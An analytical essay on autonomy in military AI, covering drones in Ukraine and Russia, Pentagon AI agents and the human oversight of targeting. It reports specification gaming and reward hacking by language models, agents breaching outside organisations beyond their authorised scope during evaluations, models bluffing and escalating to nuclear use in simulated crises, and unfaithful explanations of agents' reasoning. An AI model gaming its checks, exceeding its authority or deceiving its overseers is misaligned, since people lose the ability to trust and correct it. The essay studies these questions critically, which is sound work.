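However, training may never find the behaviour that scores best. A reinforcement learner has to happen to try an action before the reward can strengthen it. Somebody would have had to build a simulation in which the operator has a location, the drone can shoot at it, and the vetoes stop when the operator dies. Paul Scharre, who helped develop Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, commented on the story in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled* (2023). He said that surprises in reinforcement learning rarely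 involve an agent understanding its situation and turning on its controller. They mostly come from agents taking directions literally or finding hacks in the reward.

The War Zone raised a better objection when it asked how the drone could have fired at all if it needed human approval, and why its makers used points to discourage attacks on friendly forces when they could have blocked them outright. Engineers can build a weapon that cannot fire until it receives a coded approval, with no software command that bypasses this requirement. The size of the penalty would then not matter, because shooting the operator or the tower would need approval too. In the design Hamilton described, the operator was supposed to be in the loop, but a refusal only affected the drone's score and did not prevent it from firing.

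Jack Shanahan, a retired general who played a major part in Project Maven, told DefenseScoop that he did not think the story could have happened as Hamilton told it, and that the Pentagon's review under Directive 3000.09 would have caught anything like it. He is probably right about a drone as crude as this one, but reviewers can only close loopholes they think of, and in the story nobody had thought that the drone might attack the tower.

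### Gaming in real systems

Researchers have seen many harmless versions of Hamilton's story. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program that earned points along the course of a boat-racing game. The best method it found was to circle a harbour endlessly, repeatedly setting the boat on fire, and never finish the race. *Key Concepts in AI Safety Specification in Machine Learning*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes a noughts-and-crosses program that won by making moves that crashed its opponent's software. Scharre's favourite is a program that learned to pause Tetris just before the last brick fell, so it could never lose.

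Games are very different from weapons, and newer models, which can interpret an instruction in plain English, might do better. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested such models in eight settings where a model could score highly by doing something unwanted. In one, a language model had to complete a batch of tasks, but the file describing one of them was empty. According to the model's instructions, the checking program would look only for an answer in the right format. The researchers counted it as gaming if the model invented an answer and did not mention the missing file. In another, the model was short of its sales quota on the last day of the quarter and could reach it only by logging an invalid sale.

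Every leading model they tested gamed the specification at least some of the time in most of the settings. The researchers also compared four models before and after reinforcement learning, and all four gamed the specification more often afterwards, by 32 to 170 per cent. These are relative increases, so a rise from 10 to 27 per cent would count as 170 per cent. Telling a model not to exploit particular features of its surroundings reduced gaming substantially but did not eliminate it.

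That training included a lot of mathematics and coding, and gaming rose most in the coding settings, by 301 per cent on average. It also rose by 43 per cent in the others, such as sales and customer service. This result is the closest the measurements here come to showing a goal learned wrongly in training, because a habit that worked in one kind of task seems to have carried over to different ones. Part of the rise occurred because some models could not get far enough in the harder tasks to cheat before the extra training. The settings were built to tempt the models, so the rates do not predict how often a military system would behave this way.

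A system can earn its reward without doing its real task, and this problem doesn't seem limited to primitive game-players. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a technical text, treats it as an everyday engineering nuisance and gives the example of a drone, rewarded for radio coverage, that hovers close to its users while its battery runs dangerously low. It advises recording how well the system does the real task separately from the training reward. This is easy in a boat-racing game, because anyone can see that the boat hasn't finished the race. It is much harder in targeting, where the real measure is whether the people in a targeted truck were fighters, and an armed force may never find out.

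### The strike on Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine. One failed to clear an apartment building, struck a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48, according to The Insider.

The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing aircraft that Russia mass-produces. The day after the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence ministry, said that Russia had begun putting AI on ordinary Molniyas. In NV's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026), he describes aircraft that have no antennas, control channel or satellite navigation and instead navigate by camera. He said they usually run YOLOv5, a widely available model for detecting objects in images. Because the aircraft have no radio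 link, Ukraine's jammers have no signal to disrupt.

Seven weeks later the New York Times published an investigation of the strike. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, explains how Ukrainian specialists think the drones work. An operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. As it gets close, the software looks for the kinds of object it has been trained to recognise, such as propane tanks, and picks one to hit. The fatal drone flew in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting.

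The computer that apparently made this choice was an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small module for robots and cameras that anybody can buy. Tom's Hardware gives a starting price of $249 and notes that US export controls cover AI chips for data centres but not modules like this one. Nvidia says it does not sell the modules in Russia, does not design them for military purposes, and cannot track them after sale. Nobody had encrypted the module's contents, so Ukrainian investigators could look at the terrain pictures the drone used for navigation and read the code that listed the classes of object it was to attack.

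Such a list is readable because people wrote it, but it does not show which objects the model would classify as propane tanks. That depends on the model's weights, and the model might have mistaken a white water tank for a propane tank.

| Choice | Who or what made it | What the claim rests on |
|---|---|---|
| To attack this petrol station | Operators, before launch | Ukrainian officials and specialists |
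| Which kinds of object to attack | The people who prepared the software | Code that Ukrainian investigators read |
| The exact point to hit | The onboard software | An inference from the code and the missing antennas |
| To hit the apartment building | Nobody | Investigators' account of the crash |

Almost all of this evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, which has an obvious interest in how the world sees Russian weapons. Some of it has outside support. Ukrainian officials showed the reporters two other drones that had failed to explode, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules inside them were from the reporters' photographs. But Meduza notes that the newspaper's article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people, and Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

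The missing antennas rule out a pilot steering the drone by radio in its last seconds, but they do not rule out that somebody picked one particular tank from a photograph before launch and loaded the picture. The evidence against that is the list of object classes, which shows what the software was able to choose but not what it had chosen when the drone hit the wall. The account is probably right, because it is consistent and similar wreckage had turned up before 6 July, but its central point still lacks independent confirmation.

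Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, called the strike the first documented case of civilian deaths caused by a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting. That description covers only civilian deaths and Russian drones. Ukraine's former defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, told the New York Times that Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024.

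### Did the drone exceed its programming?

If the Ukrainian account is correct, the drone followed its programming until it hit the wall. People chose the city and the petrol station and decided that propane tanks were worth attacking. The software then found an object of a type on their list. The drone would not meet China's definition of an autonomous weapon, which requires the weapon to learn and expand its functions.

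The crash departed from the plan, but only in a way that any aircraft can. Without it, the drone would have dived into a propane tank at a petrol station with people nearby, and could easily have killed more of them. Whoever launched it could have foreseen civilian deaths whether the software worked or failed.

Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, told the New York Times that "Machines are making decisions to strike." This is true in a narrow sense. People decided to strike that petrol station, and the machine chose which object there to dive at. People gave up the chance to change their minds, because once the drone was in the air, nobody could see who was sheltering at the petrol station or call off the attack. They would not have regained that chance if the drone had followed its specification more closely.

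### Weapons that learn in the field

As far as anyone has shown, the Molniya's model had finished learning before take-off. A system that keeps learning in use would fit the popular fear much more closely, because its behaviour could change into something its makers had never seen.

*When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*, a commentary by the researcher Ayeza Areej in Homeland Security News Wire, contrasts static systems, which learn from a fixed set of data, with continual learning systems, which keep updating after deployment. Developers can test a static system in known scenarios, measure its performance, and give commanders results that will still apply next month. Areej argues that an adaptive weapon's certification is no longer certain once the weapon meets conditions absent from the tests.

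A test result applies only to the set of weights that was tested. Suppose evaluators show a detector 1,000 harmless vehicles and it wrongly flags ten, an error rate of one per cent. The armed forces then field it with software that adjusts the weights every night using the day's footage. After a month and 30 updates, the error rate may have fallen to half a per cent or risen to five, but the certified rate would still be one per cent. Retesting after each update would fix this in principle, but it would remove much of the speed that makes learning in the field attractive.

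A system that learns in the field also has less reliable labels to learn from. People label the pictures with some care in the laboratory, but in combat the system would have to learn from its own guesses or from the clicks of a busy operator. If it mistakes a tractor for a launcher and the operator accepts the label, the update makes the same mistake more likely. An enemy can exploit this. Areej lists camouflage, deception and electronic warfare as ways to distort what an adaptive system observes, and cheap decoys might be enough to teach it to look for the wrong thing.

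Fifty drones that learned separately would soon hold 50 different models, and testing one would reveal little about the other 49. If one drone killed a family in a car, the weights that led it to do so might have been destroyed with it. Areej is concerned that blame could be spread among the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it.

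There seems to be no public evidence that any weapon now in service acts beyond its programming. Areej, who is worried about such weapons, says the Zaporizhzhia strike was not a case of it. She says the same of ten Ukrainian drones that, according to a June 2026 report, found and killed Russian soldiers on their own after losing contact with their operators. The lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that no weapon does this, because armed forces rarely publish how they update their models. But there are practical reasons to believe that none does, at least among attack drones. A drone that explodes on its target destroys whatever it has just learned, and one without an antenna cannot pass anything on.

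Engineers can get most of the same benefit by collecting footage, retraining the model at a base and loading the new version onto the next batch. Russia may be doing something like this with the Molniya. Beskrestnov thinks it spent several years trying to train a network for an earlier drone, the V2U, succeeded, and is now transferring the result to the Molniya, which it builds in far larger numbers. A weapon that improves this way can also behave differently from one month to the next, but a person decides when to release each version and can test it first.

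## AI agents that interpret orders and choose their own steps

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out a series of steps towards a goal. Each step depends on what the agent has just read, so it can act differently from one hour to the next with the same weights, whereas a detector that engineers retrain at a base changes its behaviour only when somebody loads the new version. The Pentagon is now connecting agents to its intelligence and targeting systems.

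### From labels to steps

A vision model that draws boxes around trucks is a classifier. Once it has labelled a picture, people or written rules determine what happens next. An agent starts from a goal stated in ordinary words. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) describes how the agent's language model then plans steps that might achieve the goal, calls a tool such as a database search or a camera, examines the result, and repeats the cycle if it hasn't reached the goal. It also keeps a memory of earlier steps.

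With older command software, people had to foresee each goal and program it before the operation, for example by setting an alert for anything that crosses a perimeter. Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, contrasts this with a commander who thinks a hostage is on one of several trucks and asks an AI agent which one. The agent could detect that three cameras had each recorded a little blue that matched the hostage's clothes, and give a probable answer, even if nobody had written a rule about blue clothing.

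Most of her examples concern data fusion, combining reports from different sources into one picture. If radar shows a vehicle moving at 45 miles an hour and a camera shows one moving at 38, an agent might conclude that both readings come from the same vehicle. If there are actually two, the map will leave one out.

### One order at a port

Suppose a naval officer types "monitor this port and flag threats" to an AI agent, and that the port has 300 ship movements a day. The agent can search ship-tracking records, watch harbour cameras, request satellite images and read translated radio traffic. It has to make at least ten decisions before the officer sees anything.

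| Choice | What the agent might choose | What the officer might have preferred |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a threat | Anything that could attack a warship | Smuggled drone parts as well |
| Where the port ends | The harbour and its anchorage | The road to the fuel depot too |
| Which subgoals to pursue | Identify each ship, then look for odd movements | Start with ships from two named countries |
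| Which sensors to use | Tracking records, with cameras only if a record is missing | Cameras all the time |
| What counts as normal | The past 30 days | The same season last year |
| How to settle conflicting reports | Trust the camera over the radar | Mark the conflict as unresolved |
| What to remember | Fishing boats in the north basin are harmless | Check them again every night |
| When to ask a person | Only if two sensors agree on a weapon | Whenever a ship stops transmitting its position |
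| What to report | Three ships | Twenty ships, with lower confidence |
| How to word it | "Probable weapons transfer" | "Crates moved at night, contents unknown" |

A different choice in any row could change what the officer learns. None of the agent's choices is a malfunction, and the order is too vague for any of them to clearly break it. "Beyond its programming" is therefore a poor test for agents, because the broader the instruction, the fewer actions count as exceeding it.

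Small mismatches also add up. If an agent makes ten independent choices, and each has a 95 per cent chance of matching what the officer would have wanted, all ten match in only about 60 per cent of cases. The real figure could be better, since a later step may correct an earlier one and some mismatches are trivial.

A junior officer given the same order would have to make the same ten choices, but her superior could ask why she had ignored the fishing boats and learn something from her answer. An agent will also give an answer, but it may be misleading. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which the reasoning agents gave did not reflect what had driven their actions.

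### The Pentagon's Agent Network

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration has rebranded as the Department of War, announced a system called Agent Network. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the system's agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options within seconds. The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the project with the regional commands for the Pacific, Latin America and Europe. The office became the Super Intelligence Office in November, according to Soldier Systems (2026). The companies involved include Palantir and Lumbra, which makes software for coordinating agents.

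MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the network's first uses will involve military decision-making and "predictive targeting", which presumably means forecasting where targets will appear. People are to keep "supervisory roles".

The department says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This is plausible if "select" means to identify a target for engagement, as it does in Directive 3000.09. An agent that reports three of the 300 ships at the hypothetical port has not selected a target in that sense, but it has removed the other 297 from the officer's attention. The assurance covers the final choice of target but leaves open who or what made the earlier choices.

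The assurance also describes the network as it stood at launch. The Department of War's (2026) AI strategy, published in January, gave the project a wider remit, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". On the day of the launch, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV said the Pentagon had revised its targeting doctrine in April. In a chapter about the future, the new doctrine describes systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put the human on the loop. The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight.

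It's uncertain how well the agents will do this work. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) cites Vishal Sikka, a former chief executive of the software company SAP. He argues that a language model can do only a limited amount of computation for each fragment of text it handles, so it will inevitably make things up when a task needs more. An agent can pass some of that computation to other software, so his argument is weaker for tasks like calculating a ship's course than for judging why the ship is there. Illia Pashkov, who edits a publication about AI agents, told Defense One that he had watched agents do weeks of analysts' work in an afternoon. He also mentioned a company whose agent wiped a live database.

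An intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that there was enthusiasm for letting Pentagon staff build their own agents, but that governing them all would be nearly impossible. The American Bazaar reports that users of GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in five months. Most of these probably do office work, but nobody could inspect that many individually.

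### Why Davidovic thinks some agents are unfit for the kill chain

Davidovic's paper of April 2026 argues that armed forces cannot justifiably use some agents in the kill chain. Her argument doesn't depend on the agents making mistakes. It runs as follows:

1. The use of AI in lethal operations is justified only if people exercise judgement and control suited to the context. Davidovic takes this from existing policy, including the Geneva expert group's text and the REAIM process, a series of international summits on military AI.
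2. Whatever else that standard requires, a person's judgement must be part of the explanation for the outcome. Somebody who asks why a strike hit one target and not another should find human judgement among the main reasons.
3. The main reasons for a strike are the intentions behind the operation and the data that identified the target. Data fusion and intelligence analysis therefore explain much of the outcome.
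4. When a language-model agent does that work, initiative and interpretation pass from people to the agent.
5. Human judgement then no longer explains the outcome in the way the standard requires, so armed forces cannot use such agents for this work and still meet the standard.

Davidovic argues that initiative and interpretation pass to the agent, based on what makes agents useful. An agent can choose when it has enough evidence and when to consult a person. Even if engineers write a rule about when to consult, the language model may be what interprets it. The agent also divides an order such as "maintain air superiority over sector 7" into subgoals, and can reorder them when a new radar track appears. Its memory can lead it to treat two situations differently even though they look identical to an observer, who then can't tell whether the agent made a mistake or was acting on information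 the observer didn't have.

Her conclusion covers only language-model agents that fuse data or manage battles in lethal operations. She acknowledges that there is no public evidence that such an agent is central to Lattice, the Anduril command platform she uses as her main example.

Davidovic uses a comparison to answer the objection that a commander still approves the strike. A police officer tells a prosecutor that someone resembling the accused was nearby and that the accused has the right type of gun, but leaves out a video that gives the accused an alibi. The prosecutor then charges an innocent man. The officer's choice of evidence is the main explanation for the charge, even though the prosecutor signed the papers.

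The comparison works for the case it describes, but a prosecutor who asks about alibis and can open the police file is doing more than signing. Her judgement loses its value when she cannot find out what the officer left out. The commander in the truck example was in that position, having never seen the report about the building firm. If an agent returned the reports it had discarded along with its conclusions, the commander would have more evidence to judge, but reading it would take much longer.

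Davidovic's argument also doesn't clearly separate agents from older software. She accepts that human involvement can meaningfully reduce the risks of object-recognition systems that identify targets. But these systems' weights also help explain why one truck appeared on the screen and another didn't. The difference seems to be one of degree. A detector makes one kind of learned judgement at a fixed point in the process, whereas an agent makes many kinds and chooses when to make them. Her conclusion is convincing for an agent with an order as open as the one at the port, but becomes less convincing as the task narrows.

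### Narrow tasks and review of each step

An armed force could give each agent a narrow task. For example, one agent might only translate radio intercepts, while written rules determine which translations reach an analyst. The agent could still translate badly, but it would not choose what counts as a threat. This approach is compatible with Davidovic's position, since she objects only to a subset of agents and recommends that some of the controls on an agent not depend on a language model's interpretation. But the armed force would lose most of the flexibility that made agents attractive, since a translation agent cannot find a hostage.

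The limits also have to last. U.S. Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks and attacks those of adversaries, began in April 2026 with agents for a handful of roles. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports the command's leader, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, as saying that all the work still has a human in the loop and that people check it daily. But the command plans to give the agents more freedom as they prove reliable. "How do we incrementally reduce the guardrails over time?" Eubank asked, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Army Cyber Command maps a cyber protection team of AI agents*.

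People could instead exercise their judgement in advance, when they design and test the agent. A ship's crew does something similar when it turns on the Phalanx gun's automatic mode, but the Phalanx follows the same rules in every engagement, so the crew knows roughly what it has authorised. Davidovic replies that an agent's subgoals and memory change with circumstances, until neither the developers' intentions nor the commander's can explain what it does. She concedes that one of the most important questions in the debate is how far human judgement can be from the outcome and still count.

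Having people review every step looks safer, but whether they could do it in real time depends on how many steps the agent takes. Davidovic considers it impossible because there is too much to read, and expects that only another AI system could do it. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral, estimated in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* that the US military was processing roughly a thousand potential targets a day in its operation against Iran. If an agent took 12 steps for each target and a reviewer spent 30 seconds on each step, the review would take 100 hours of work a day. An army could easily supply the 13 people needed to do that in eight-hour shifts. With 200 steps per target, it would need more than 200 people, about ten times as many as in the 18th Airborne Corps' Maven cell.

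The review would also use up the time the agent saved. Reviewing 12 steps at 30 seconds each takes six minutes, while the Pentagon wants options within seconds. And a log lists only what the agent did, so if the agent never opened the report about the building firm, the reviewer could approve all 12 steps without learning that the report existed.

### Reviewers who get worse at reviewing

Mitchell and two colleagues argued in an August 2026 paper that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities people need to oversee them. More staff alone would not solve this problem. Two of the three researchers work at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

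Much of their evidence on agents comes from programmers who use them to write code. The agents repeatedly ask for permission to continue, and users develop "approval fatigue" and stop looking closely at what they approve. Experienced developers take shortcuts, such as relying on an agent's plan to predict what it will do, or assuming that code is correct because it passes automated tests. In studies of chatbots, people took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy. An officer who reads a well-written paragraph about a ship could easily do the same.

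The loss of skill takes longer. In 1983 the researcher Bainbridge described an "irony of automation". The more a system does, the less its operator practises, so the operator is least prepared when the system needs help. An analyst who has spent two years approving an agent's ship reports may no longer be able to write one. Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop, in which careless approvals become training data and later models are trained to treat the approved steps as acceptable.

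This position paper reviews other people's research and includes no experiment on soldiers. Some of the evidence is preliminary, such as a finding that people who write essays with a language model show less brain connectivity. A reviewer who knows that a mistake could kill someone may stay more alert than a programmer approving a change to a file, or may be more tired. According to the paper, rotation, training and deliberate pauses in the software can counteract the decline. The evidence is a good reason not to rely on step-by-step review alone, but it doesn't show that such review is useless.

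### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested what language models choose to do when put in charge of invented conflicts. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations set in three regions, with GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5 and LLaMA-3.1 acting for nations over many turns. He measured how often the models targeted civilian objects, how often they targeted objects with both civilian and military uses, and how much civilian harm they tolerated, using a score for simulated civilian casualties.

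All three models violated the legal principle of distinction, which forbids attacks on civilian objects, with breach rates between 16.7 and 66.7 per cent. LLaMA-3.1 chose an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. The average harm score rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late turns, so a shorter test would have understated the harm.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated games, with 329 turns in all. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intended action and then chose its real one, so it could lie about its intentions. It picked from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war, without seeing the other side's choice for that turn.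 Occasionally the simulation replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one, to represent an accident, and informed only that model of the change.

Both sides made nuclear threats or gestures in 95 per cent of the games. This figure is easy to mistake for the rate of nuclear use, which was lower and varied by model:

| Share of a model's games that reached each level | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
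|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear threats or gestures | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Use of tactical nuclear weapons | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

GPT-5.2 reached all-out war twice, both times because an accident raised a less extreme choice to the maximum. Only Gemini 3 Flash chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, however badly it was losing.

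GPT-5.2 crossed the line to tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of games without a deadline and in every game with one. In one game it showed restraint for most of 18 turns and then, on the last turn, chose an expanded nuclear campaign, which it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he can't fully separate their effect from that of the story.

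### What simulations can and cannot show

Both studies found plenty of counterexamples to the belief that an off-the-shelf model will reliably spare civilians or avoid nuclear weapons, and a few clear ones are enough to refute it. The simulations can also be used to compare models under the same conditions. Payne's results suggest that testers should vary the time pressure as well as the scenario, because a model that looks passive without a deadline may be very aggressive with one.

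Simulations cannot establish how often a fielded system would behave this way. Drinkall doesn't claim to predict how models adapted for military use will act. Payne's models played national leaders, and the briefing gave at least one of them a risk-tolerant personality. The games always produced a winner. An agent that drafts options for a staff officer has a different job and different instructions, and a person reads its output before anything happens. Developers have released newer models since both studies.

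*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) reports that several models refused to answer when researchers asked them directly about using nuclear weapons, but all nine models took part when the researchers presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A model's willingness to launch in a game may therefore be partly a response to being told that it is a game. A refusal in conversation also does not guarantee that the same model will refuse inside a planning tool.

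Payne describes an earlier experiment by Lamparth and colleagues (2024) that compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected their choices.

Payne's models were permitted to choose nuclear weapons from their list of options, so they did not exceed their authority by using them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises simulations in which models launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands, which is closer to the popular fear. The paper also argues that no current method can verify whether an advanced model in military use would make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

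### Agents that went beyond their authorised scope

Commercial agents exceeded their authorised scope in several tests during 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cyber evaluation. OpenAI published its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* in August, as did METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, with an independent investigation. METR found that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, which resembles specification gaming. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

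No comparable military incident is on the public record. Eubank said on 12 October 2026 that none of Army Cyber Command's agents "have strayed to this point", according to The Vanguard USA, and he credited the command's tight framework. This is weak evidence, because a commander is describing his own programme, and its agents have worked only in a closed test environment and on the Army's part of the Pentagon's network.

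The same command is seeking agents to attack adversaries' networks, under a programme codenamed ECHOTRIBBLE. The project page says such an agent "must operate with minimal human oversight" and should report back to the Army as little as possible, according to Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026). Nobody outside the programme knows whether a working version exists. Experts warn that the agents could pass through civilian networks, such as a water utility's, on the way to a target. If an agent damaged the utility by mistake, the Army might not find out unless the utility noticed.

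## How people hand decisions to machines by degrees

Army Cyber Command plans to give its AI agents more freedom as they prove reliable. In this kind of gradual delegation, people widen the range of things a machine may do without human approval, while the machine still does what its makers built it to do.

Delegating decisions to a machine may leave only a changed setting or a new paragraph in a manual, whereas unintended behaviour usually leaves something to investigate, such as a crash or a strike on the wrong building. Better engineering can speed up delegation even as it reduces unintended behaviour.

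Suppose a drone's software picks the wrong object in 20 of every 100 attacks, and an operator who approves each attack catches 15 of those mistakes, leaving five. Engineers then improve the software until it errs in only two of every 100 attacks. The operator now prevents one or two mistakes per 100 attacks instead of 15, but still takes time and needs a radio link, so a commander could reasonably decide to do without the operator. If the brigade then launches 1,000 attacks instead of 100 because it no longer needs an operator for each one, it will make 20 mistaken strikes instead of five, even though the software errs a tenth as often and nobody has misused it.

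### Ukraine's drones, from pilot to onboard selection

In Ukraine, small attack drones have moved towards autonomy in distinct steps. At first, a pilot watched the drone's camera and steered it by radio until it hit. Jamming often cut the picture in the last few hundred metres, where the drone flies low and the jammers are close. Engineers responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has marked and steers the drone into it. With onboard selection, people choose only an area and the kinds of object to attack, and the software finds and attacks a target.

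| Design | Who chooses the target | Who steers at the end | What happens if jamming cuts the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piloted drone | The pilot | The pilot | The attack usually fails |
| Locked-on final approach | The pilot | The software | The drone carries on to the chosen target |
| Onboard selection | The software, within limits that people set | The software | Nothing changes |

The Decoder's *Ukraine captures a Russian position using only drones and ground robots* summarises a March 2025 CSIS report based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and manufacturers. The locked-on approach raised hit rates from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. Crews that used to need eight or nine drones to hit a target often needed only one or two. One company sells a suitable navigation module for $50 to $100. Manufacturers have a reason to quote good numbers, but salesmanship alone probably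 doesn't explain such a large improvement.

The time between a pilot's approval and the drone's impact can also grow without any change of design. CSIS found that the range at which software recognised targets had grown from 300 metres to about one kilometre in combat, and to two in good conditions. If a drone flies at 100 kilometres an hour and its pilot approves a target as soon as the software recognises it, the drone hits 11 seconds after approval from 300 metres away and 36 seconds after approval from one kilometre. From two kilometres it takes 72 seconds, which is long enough for a soldier to surrender or a civilian car to pull up.

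Some operations fall between the designs in the table. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, operators selected the final groups of targets on their screens. According to Just Security, each drone could still adjust its path after losing the signal, identify and rank targets with its own camera, and detonate by itself.

Letting a drone select its own target, rather than fly itself to one a pilot has locked onto, is a fairly small technical step. The software already recognises tanks, vehicles and infantry, and a programmer could have the drone attack the highest-scoring object in an area instead of showing it to a pilot. Making it choose reliably would be much harder. The main barrier in Ukraine is a defence ministry rule. According to the Ukrainian news report *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, published by Glavcom,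 the ministry forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack and requires a person to identify and confirm the target.

### The ten drones near Chasiv Yar

On 10 June 2026, New Scientist reported that Ukraine had once crossed that barrier. Its source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, who was speaking at a press event held by the Ukrainian embassy. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut, in around mid-2024.

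In a test reported by Glavcom, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes, then switched to what Kokhanovskyy called "Terminator" mode. They searched a set area and attacked whatever their software recognised there. The operators had no video and could not intervene. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, according to Tom's Hardware. The crews had switched the mode on deliberately, so, as Tom's Hardware points out, this was neither an accident nor a case of AI going rogue. If his account is true, the test was a case of complete delegation, in which people chose the area and left the machines to decide who would die there.

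The evidence is thin. Channel 24's *Автономний український дрон таємно знищував російських солдатів* reports that nobody has released video of the attack. Crews sent piloted drones over the area afterwards, found what Kokhanovskyy described as a couple of soldiers and one truck, and inferred the rest. The sector is heavily contested, so artillery or an ordinary drone might have killed the same soldiers. Kokhanovskyy also has a commercial interest, because he is developing automatic interceptors to stop Russia's Shahed attack drones. The ministry's rule still requires a person to confirm each interception.

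Kyiv has not confirmed the test. The former defence minister Fedorov may not have meant the same ten drones when he spoke of autonomous killings in 2024, but his statement makes it harder to dismiss Kokhanovskyy's claim as a sales pitch. Such a test probably took place, but it is not known how well the drones distinguished soldiers from other people.

Ukraine apparently never repeated the test. Major Danylo Polozhukhno, whose drone regiment had no part in it, told New Scientist that his unit's drones lock on to targets and guide themselves over the last metres, but that an operator is always involved. Kokhanovskyy says, however, that officials are already talking to defence companies about relaxing the rule.

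Accounts differ on how common onboard target selection has become, perhaps partly because they date from different years. In March 2025, CSIS found that weapons which find, select and engage targets by themselves did not exist on the Ukrainian battlefield. In June 2026, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* reported that drones there were increasingly able to choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. The main public evidence about Russia's drones also came after the CSIS report. In June 2025, Ukrainian intelligence said the V2U drone could select targets on board, and the Zaporizhzhia strike followed in July 2026.

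### The argument for dropping human approval

Officials who want to relax human approval tend to give three reasons, which together make an argument:

1. Jamming cuts the link between the operator and the weapon.
2. Machines increasingly decide engagements faster than a person can.
3. Adversaries will let their weapons attack without human approval, and a force that holds back will lose to them.
4. Armed forces must therefore stop requiring a human to approve each attack.

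Jamming defeats a pilot who has to steer until impact, but a pilot can avoid this by approving the target half a minute earlier and letting the drone guide itself the rest of the way. Ukrainian hit rates rose because of drones that guided themselves to a target a person had picked, so most of the benefit was available without letting the machine choose. If a locked-on drone already hits 70 to 80 per cent of the time, letting it choose for itself can add at most 20 to 30 percentage points against the same targets. Crews can also fly drones on a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot affect, though the cable limits their range.

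Onboard target selection is more useful when the link fails before anyone has seen a target. Suppose a brigade wants to attack supply trucks on a road 50 kilometres behind the front, and jamming covers the last 20 kilometres. Its drone can either search for the trucks on its own or fly to fixed coordinates, which the trucks may have left. The argument from jamming holds for this mission, but nobody can check whether the vehicle the drone has found is a supply truck or a bus.

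Speed is a strong reason to hand decisions to machines in air defence, as with the Phalanx gun, because the time to react can be too short for human review. Most attacks on the ground leave more time, even in a fast campaign, and more reviewers working in parallel can handle a large number of strikes. US Central Command claimed that it struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its operation against Iran, according to Areej's commentary in Homeland Security News Wire. That is about one target every 86 seconds, but with 50 officers on duty round the clock, each target could have had about 72 minutes of one officer's time.

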